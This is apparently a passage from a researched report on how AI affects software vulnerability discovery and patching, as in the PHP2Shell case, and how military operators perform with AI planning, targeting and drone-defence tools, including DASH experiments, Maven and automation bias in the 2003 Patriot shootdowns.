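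In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details, and he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic says it withholds the details because publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. That seems fair for individual flaws, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the totals.

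OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, under which it limits its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders it trusts and lets security companies build its models into their products. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a part of Daybreak for open-source software, in which security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, has committed its entire security research organisation to the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* says this is for organisations that protect essential services but have few security resources.

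### A tenfold rise in discovery

Many of the people who receive these reports are volunteers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) gives them a stock reply to people who report flaws, with the line "I maintain this project in my spare time." Some reports are also wrong. Of the five vulnerabilities Mythos reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* describes others as inundated with AI-generated fixes, most of them useless.

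Anthropic says that high- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because the figure presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws at the time.

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog builds up. Suppose a project receives 10 reports of real flaws a month and its maintainers can repair 12. AI then raises the number of reports to 100 a month, while the maintainers still manage 12. The backlog grows by 100 − 12 = 88 flaws a month:

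| | 10 reports a month | 100 reports a month |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs each month | 10 | 12 |
| Backlog after 1 month | 0 | 88 |
| Backlog after 6 months | 0 | 528 |
| Backlog after 12 months | 0 | 1,056 |

If the maintainers work through the reports in order, any that arrive after the first 12 days wait more than three months, roughly the usual limit before publication. A flaw reported at the end of the year waits 1,056 / 12 = 88 months, more than seven years.

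Finding ten times as many flaws has raised the number of repairs by only two a month. The unrepaired flaws were in the software before anyone reported them, but attackers with similar tools can find them too, or learn about them from leaked reports.

Picking out the dangerous flaws would help a great deal. If 10 of the 100 are serious, the maintainers have time for all of those and two others. But they would need to know which 10, and the model's ratings have been a poor guide so far. Among the findings in the Glasswing ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories.

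Checking reports also takes time away from repairs. If each repair takes two working days, 12 repairs fill 24 days. If 10 mistaken reports arrive with the 100 real ones and each of the 110 takes an hour to check, checking takes nearly 14 of those days and leaves time for only five repairs. Human review before a report goes out, as in Glasswing and Patch the Planet, moves that work to people paid to do it.

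To stop the backlog growing, the maintainers would have to work about eight times as fast. AI can help by drafting patches. Anthropic says that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. It says they were faster than the maintainers largely because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. This would fit the argument that organisations limit defence more than technique does. However, Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the flaws, and many may have been easy to fix.

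### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) counts only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors responsible for PHP. An outside audit in 2024 had focused on the most critical code because money was short, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

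While working on that audit's findings, a developer noticed signs of the first flaw. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that nobody could see how an attacker would use it, and that every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The maintainers could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled. They later called this an organisational failure.

AI helped restart the process. On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began a new audit using OpenAI's tools. On 11 August, its researcher Ryan Austin reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI's researchers identified the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, started its own investigation on 19 August and reported another route five days later. Repair then became the maintainers' first priority, but it still took 71 days from Austin's report to the release. The maintainers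 had to preserve compatibility and speed, and to deal with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports from July onwards.

Wiz claims that one researcher with AI did in a week what would have taken a top team months, as Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* reports. If so, AI made the researcher vastly more productive, but this is the company's estimate of its own work. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured what the AI would have found alone. Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

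The maintainers had given distributors the patches in advance so that everyone could update at once, but the secret did not hold. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* together give this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
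| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor, publishes repaired software over six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP maintainers release the patches, a day ahead of schedule |
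| 45 minutes later | Cloudflare has seen tens of thousands of attempts |
| 2 hours later | Cloudflare has seen hundreds of thousands |

The first attempted attack therefore came four days before the patch. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, says that AI can shorten the time between a patch and the first attempted attack to hours or minutes, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. The PHP timing is compatible with his claim but is poor evidence for it, because the leaks gave attackers a head start before the patch was public.

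Installing the fixes was slow for reasons that AI does little about. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The PHP project offered minimal fixes for three of those older versions, but only as source code that users had to build themselves (*News Archive*, 2026). It warned that no other setting gave complete protection. Customers of shared hosting had to wait for their provider. Some organisations took their sites down, including 32 UK government services.

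Attackers made millions of attempts, but about three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. A working attack depends on how the particular server arranges its memory, which is hard to learn from outside. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* says the security company Sophos withdrew its report of a successful breach. However, a researcher recorded attackers running code on his decoy servers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both to its list of flaws known to be exploited. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes an expert who expects confirmed breaches to surface weeks or months later.

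AI's role in finding the flaws is well documented, but its use in the attacks is mostly suspected. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* finds no proof that AI explains the attempt of 17 October, and Amazon does not know how that attacker learned of the flaws. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* says it is unclear whether the later attempts used AI. The best evidence comes from Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7, who told ITPro that AI had clearly written many of the exploits in circulation for people who lacked the expertise to make them work. If he is right, AI greatly increased the number of attempted attacks but may have caused few additional break-ins.

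### How much is a head start worth?

OpenAI calls the period in which defenders have stronger models than attackers the "Defender's Window", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The case for using this window depends on r, the chance that attackers would find the same flaws once they had the same models. The PHP case suggests that r can be high, since three groups found the problem within two weeks. But all three were skilled and had frontier models, and the trouble noticed in 2024 may have given at least one of them a hint. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the flaws in the Glasswing ledger before Anthropic reported them, which is a second sign that r can be high.

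Tom's Hardware raises the opposite possibility, that without AI nobody would have been able to exploit the PHP flaws and they would have stayed harmless. That might have been true in 2024, but relying on it is risky when anyone may soon be able to rent or download a model that can exploit such flaws.

A test by the security company Hacktron gives some idea of the lead defenders had in late October. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. The other three, which anyone can download, failed, one after more than 20 hours. One target is weak evidence, but the result supports the view that restricting the strongest models gave defenders some time. It may also help explain why so few break-ins followed the patches.

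The lead may still be too short. Anthropic expects many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. If downloadable models are three months behind, a flaw like PHP's, with 71 days between report and release, would leave everyone 19 days to install the patch before attackers could use such a model to find the flaw. That is far too short for the 73% on unsupported versions. Once a patch is out, attackers also need only a model that can work out what the patch changed, rather than one that can find the flaw.

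Another objection is that most defenders are outside the programmes. About 200 organisations belong to Glasswing. Everyone else benefits when a member repairs shared software, but only after installing the update, and a small charity with an old website may have nobody to do that. Early notice can protect some of them without any effort from them. Cloudflare put filters against the PHP attacks in place about nine hours before the release, including for customers on its free plan.

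Yet each additional organisation that gets early notice can also leak it. Under OpenAI's proposed procedure for such flaws, described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and test a patch, partly by using AI to look for ways around it. Selected organisations would be told next, then governments, and later a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch is released, the responders would keep helping people install it. Maintainers would decide who hears early, based on how many others an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI is still asking how long the secrecy should last, how to repair old versions, and whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to patch machines they own but can no longer log in to.

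## How do military operators perform with AI decision tools?

Military operators appear to plan much faster with AI tools, but published results don't show whether they plan better than the tools would alone. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, people working unaided produced usable plans about half the time, and the best AI tool did so 97% of the time. The Air Force gave no score for people working with the tool. Operators may have only minutes to act, or seconds if a drone is approaching, which limits what they can add.

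### Where AI enters military defence

AI can help at several points between a sensor detecting something and a weapon firing. It can sort the data, since sensors now collect far more than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

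Software can also propose targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at a US Army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and picked out a disused tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Other tools propose courses of action, or steer a drone or interceptor towards a target the operator has chosen.

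Whether using an AI decision tool counts as defence depends more on the task than on the software. Shooting down a missile heading for a base and moving aircraft off a damaged airfield are both defensive. Picking a target for an airstrike usually isn't, although a country under invasion may do it to stop the invasion. Most of the figures below come from tools for striking targets or from a mixture of tasks, so they apply only partly to air and drone defence. Both jobs involve recognising an object and matching a weapon to it, but defenders have to act before the missile arrives, while attackers can often wait for a better picture.

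### Choosing weapons in DASH-2

Much of the public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in April 2025. Programmers get about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle planning, and operators try them out. An Air Force press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), quotes a colonel who said that machine support could greatly speed up decisions and improve them.

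The main figures that officials have given for the later experiments, including a larger one called MASH, are these:

| Experiment | Task | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds, with similar accuracy | No figure |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draw up a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable (best tool) | No figure |
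| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning steps in a row | 50 to 60 minutes per task (one officer's estimate) | No figure | Five or six tasks in that time (same officer) |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draw up plans | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, six companies and one military team watched crews choose weapons unaided, then built tools to help them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and that these were as accurate as people's solutions.

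Officials' other figures for DASH-2 differ widely. DefenseScoop quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that the machines were 16 times as fast as people and produced 30 times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force says the machines produced ten plans in 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. By his figures, the machines were 120 times as fast but produced only about three times as many plans. The two officers may have been describing different tools or timing different parts of the work.

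The general also said that some of the machines' plans weren't viable. In one example, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. He said this was partly because the two-week schedule left too little time to build in checks. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

This kind of error makes the number of solutions a poor measure of how much the tools help. If software ignores cloud cover, every infrared option on its list may fail for the same reason, so a list of 300 could be little safer than a list of ten. DefenseScoop reports that the tools ranked their options by how well they fitted the commander's intent, so it would be useful to know how often the top-ranked option was sound, but the officials didn't give that figure.

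Checking also takes up some of the time that the tool saves. Suppose that 70% of a tool's options are sound, which is about what one company achieved, and that an operator needs two minutes to check each one. If the options fail independently, the operator will check an average of 1 / 0.7 = 1.4 options before finding a sound one, which takes nearly three minutes. That is still far less than 16 minutes. Generating the options took only eight seconds, so making the tool more accurate would save more time than making it faster. Ohlund said that a single fix to that company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations to more than 90%. At 90%, finding a sound option would take about 2.2 minutes of checking on average.

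### DASH-3 and its 97%

DASH-3 involved producing complete courses of action, which might combine a bomber's route with refuelling, jamming and cyber support. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included airstrikes and some defensive work, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, while the best tool took less than a minute and 97% of its plans met that standard.

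Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified imitations of the command networks because the real ones are classified.

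People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. An experienced staff working with weapons it knew would probably have done better than 48%. The result is still relevant because wars produce unfamiliar problems, and some of the people facing them will be junior and tired.

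The winning tool's developers also did a good deal of work before the timing started. They put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The time of "under a minute" leaves out that work, which someone might have to repeat whenever the data changed. That could happen often in a war, as enemy forces move and missile stocks run down.

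The 97% is the best of several results, like the top agent's score at William & Mary, and the published accounts give no scores for the other tools. An air force that had to choose its supplier before the test might have got a much weaker tool.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether software would repeat a mistake from DASH-2, when it picked an infrared weapon for a cloudy day. Because of limits in the simulation, people introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs) in DASH-3, but a plan can contain no invented facts and still fail to account for cloud cover.

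Drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software did each step with 97% reliability, its errors were independent and nobody caught any, 0.97¹³, or about 67%, of plans would be free of mistakes. Human checks between steps could raise that share considerably. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace planners by itself.

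### The missing team score

The best tool scored 97% on these problems and these people scored 48%, but those figures don't measure how well the people would have done with the tool. According to the Department of War article, the final demonstrations of DASH-2 compared crews with and without machine help, but the accuracy it reports is the software's. The public accounts of DASH-3 don't give a team score either, so neither the augmentation gain nor synergy can be calculated.

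The override condition gives some idea of how hard synergy would be. If a tool is right 97% of the time and people fix half of its bad plans, their overrides make the results worse overall once they spoil more than about one good plan in 65. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the limit is about one in five. Operators therefore had a realistic chance of improving on the DASH-2 tool that scored 70%, but only a slim chance of improving on the DASH-3 winner.

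People who write poor plans under pressure may still be good at spotting a bad one, because checking that a tanker can reach the meeting point is easier than planning the whole operation. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave operators a good foundation. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or she may have meant that plans counted as viable still needed finishing. If she meant the second, scoring plans only as viable or not viable would miss part of what the operators contributed.

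### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH that linked tools for three planning steps. The tools recommended what could be done about a target, ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools for each step, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. Linking the steps is closer to real planning, but it also means a mistake in the first step can spoil the next two.

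The closest thing to a team result comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and with the tool it completed five or six. If that is accurate, the augmentation gain in speed was very large. But it is one officer's estimate, and the crew had also had a week to get used to the problems. According to the release, the volume and quality of plans rose in the second week, while the developers were changing the software in response to feedback, so the effects of practice and better tools are hard to separate. The release gives no error rate for the extra tasks.

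Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data were still being analyzed but that early trends pointed to much faster decisions. Another DASH followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the laboratory's lead researcher as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. The release gives no speed or accuracy figures, but it mentions that software measured runs both with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force therefore seems to have the data to calculate a proper augmentation gain, and publishing it would do more to settle the matter than another experiment with the same headline result.

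### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The Maven Smart System is already in use, whereas none of the DASH tools was in 2025. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work. The system's main contractor is the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other sources on one map, and image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets. The user can then compare available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, send a strike request up the chain of command, and watch the result.

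*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history.

Some of the hundredfold saving in staff is surely real. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is even roughly right, putting all the data on one screen would save a great deal of labour without improving anyone's judgement.

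The comparison is loose, though, and it would be a mistake to credit AI with the whole difference. The corps built up its exercises from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a war, against an enemy who moved, hid and fired back. Sensors and communications had improved over the twenty years between them. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise in June 2023. She aimed to explain how the Army developed Maven, not measure its effect, and she doesn't define the "performance" that the small cell matched.

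CSIS repeats the figure but quotes it from Probasco, so it isn't a second measurement. It adds that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as was possible before. That count measures output but doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones, and planners may well have chosen many of them before the war began. CSIS also believes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it presents no test of this, and it relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

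The known accuracy figures suggest that people were still adding a lot a few years ago. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse in terrain unlike the deserts that made up much of its training data. Soldiers noticed that it recognized objects less well when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. In the pooled experiments on human-AI work, synergy was most common where people alone beat the AI, so Maven was a promising case. CSIS says that the system has improved dramatically since then, which may have raised accuracy but left people with fewer errors to catch.

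Speed can reduce what human operators contribute, even if the software stays the same. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. That may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but probably not to find out whether a family has moved into a building next to a target.

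### From approving to supervising

Drone defence leaves even less time. If sensors detect a drone three kilometres away and it flies at 50 metres a second, it arrives in 60 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at six drones in that time. If 20 arrive together, 14 get through without being fired at, even if the operator makes no mistakes.

Approving all 20 engagements as a group would remove the queue, and so would letting the software fire by itself unless the operator stopped it. But an operator watching 20 engagements in 60 seconds has three seconds for each, which is hardly enough to tell an enemy drone from a friendly one. This kind of mistake happened in 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft. A human on the loop can therefore have full authority to stop a shot but too little time to use it well.

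Operators and software can split some of the work so that a person decides while there is still time. In Ukraine, crews fly small interceptor drones at incoming ones by video link, and on some models software can take over the steering for the final seconds, when a slow reaction or a jammed signal would do the most harm. The crew identifies and chooses the target before then. This doesn't fully solve the problem of 20 drones arriving at once, because each interceptor still needs its own crew, or one crew has to work very quickly.

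It is hard to say how much AI tools improve drone defence, because public data comparing operators with and without them are scarce. Operators have had plenty of practice, since drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and the Pentagon has set up a task force to counter them. Official announcements tend to deal with equipment. For example, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued in November 2026 aims to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. A useful test would send the same number and kind of drones against crews with and without AI and count how many got through. It would also need to count the friendly or civilian aircraft each crew engaged, because a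 crew can stop many drones by firing indiscriminately.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon official said at the time that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

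The directive exempts air defence weapons from that senior review if they select and engage targets under an operator's supervision and protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The targets must be objects such as missiles and drones, not people. The directive allows operators of these weapons to supervise engagements instead of approving each one, for much the same reason as in the example of the 20 drones.

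"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. An operator with three seconds per target might meet the standard if a commander had carefully decided where and when to switch the weapon on, since that decision also takes judgement. Much would depend on how well the commander could foresee what would fly through the area, so a weapon guarding a warship in the open sea is easier to justify this way than one beside a civilian airport.

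The rules may have changed by now. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security. The Senate Armed Services Committee has also endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft also calls for systems that let commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility". The bill would not make the standard more precise, but it would make it harder to drop, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute.

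The US Army's October 2026 guidance calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and missiles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Who directs whom?

Military writers borrowed the term "centaur" from chess to describe a team in which a person is in charge and a machine supplies speed and strength. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, popularized the idea. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that future teams are more likely to have AI giving the instructions and people carrying them out. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

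They argue that software is getting better than people at many mental tasks, such as finding patterns and comparing plans. Robots still have trouble with physical tasks that any soldier can do, such as climbing through a damaged house. An army that gives each job to whoever or whatever does it best would therefore put software in command and send people through the house. If the software's orders saved lives, commanders would also find it hard to justify ignoring them.

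DASH-3 gives some support to the claim about planning, since the best tool far outscored the people, though people set the aims and wrote the briefing. Ohlund describes the software as doing a staff officer's job, preparing options for a general who still has the authority to choose. The claim about physical work fits infantry better than air defence, where drones and missiles already do most of the dangerous flying.

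Even when a person makes the final decision, software that selects and ranks the options has a lot of influence over it. A general who picks from five ranked plans in one minute can't choose a sixth that the software left out, and may not have time to find out why it ranked them as it did. The students at William & Mary were also formally in charge, but they ran almost every command their AI assistant suggested.

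Formal authority is therefore weak evidence of whether operators direct the software or follow it. Better evidence would be how often they reject its first recommendation, how often they add a plan of their own, and whether the results improve when they do. A low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent, so we also need to look at the results. The answer may also differ by rank. In the same operation, a general could overrule the software's plan after an hour's discussion while a drone crew followed its directions minute by minute.

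## How does reliance on AI change the operator?

People who rely on an AI tool may stop checking its output, lose track of what it is doing, or lose the skill to do the work without it. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. By the override condition, both hurt the team's performance, because the person corrects fewer of the AI's errors in the first case and overrules more of its right answers in the second.

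### What automation leaves to people

The classic argument about how automation changes operators comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft where a computer ran the process and a person stood by in case something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest. The computer also takes over the routine work through which operators used to learn the process and stay in practice. When operators do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

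In an invented example, an analyst investigates 40 alarms a day, 38 routine and two hard. If an AI tool takes over the routine ones, the analyst investigates 440 alarms over 220 working days instead of 8,800, and all 440 are hard.

Bainbridge saw another problem in asking operators to check the computer. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than a person, then expects a person to confirm that it is doing the job well. The person can't follow its calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called this an impossible task. "Impossible" is too strong for much of network defence, where an analyst can phone an accounts clerk and get information the tool didn't have. It better describes the task of an operator watching software rank hundreds of targets.

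### Four ways that reliance can fail

In the earlier example, a clerk's login appears in two countries within an hour. The tool labels the login harmless because the clerk seems to be travelling. The analyst reads that label first, notices a hotel booking that fits it, and closes the alarm without checking what the second login opened. A single query would have shown evidence of a break-in. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because the person acts on wrong advice.

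An analyst makes an error of omission by missing a threat that the tool does not flag. For example, the tool raises no alarm about a malicious login, and the analyst never opens the log because they have come to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Being sceptical of the tool's advice doesn't help, because the tool has given none. The analyst has to look for threats unprompted, which is hard to justify on a busy day when the tool has been right for months.

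An operator who only monitors can also lose track of the situation. Someone who runs a process by hand remembers what has just happened and knows what to expect next. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst who suddenly has to take over an incident that a tool has been handling alone lacks that context. If the intruder's breakout time is 30 minutes, 15 minutes of catching up uses half of it.

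Boredom makes this worse. According to Bainbridge, studies of vigilance show that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This is a serious problem for air defence crews, whose job one US general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The exact limit may not apply to a security analyst with other work to do.

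Even an alert and well-informed operator can lose skills through disuse. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A security operations centre could face the same problem when the senior analysts who learned to trace intrusions without AI retire.

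Bainbridge argues that operators lose skills, but she doesn't measure the loss or say how fast it happens. Some of her examples involve physical control, such as adjusting a process smoothly to a new level, which may fade differently from the ability to read a log. A direct test would measure how well analysts work without the tool before they adopt it and again some months later, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. The comparison group matters because attacks also change over those months.

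### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The shootdowns are a natural example of automation bias, but the inquiries named many other causes.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically,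 and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| Rules of engagement | They did not do enough to stop a crew from firing on a misidentified friendly aircraft in self-defence |
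| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Isolated battery | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery |
| The battery's IFF procedures | It had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used |
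| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the airmen didn't know about |
| Routes and airspace control | The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of the Patriot batteries |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

Training crews to trust the system encourages automation bias. The inquiry believed that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the crew had little reason to doubt the symbol, since the missing IFF reply was consistent with it and they couldn't see the wider air picture. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The US investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a junior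 British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken it for an Iraqi missile. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, describes in *Patriot Wars* how that led to a launch. This is his own account, not an official finding.

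After the Tornado was lost, he writes, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until a launcher was ready, which gave people time for a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

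On this account, the officer lost track of what the system would do next, and a safeguard meant to prevent another shootdown made an ordinary order dangerous. Sources disagree about how far to blame the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found they had violated standard launch procedures, although the investigation's public summary gave no details. Hawley says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and a case of hindsight bias.

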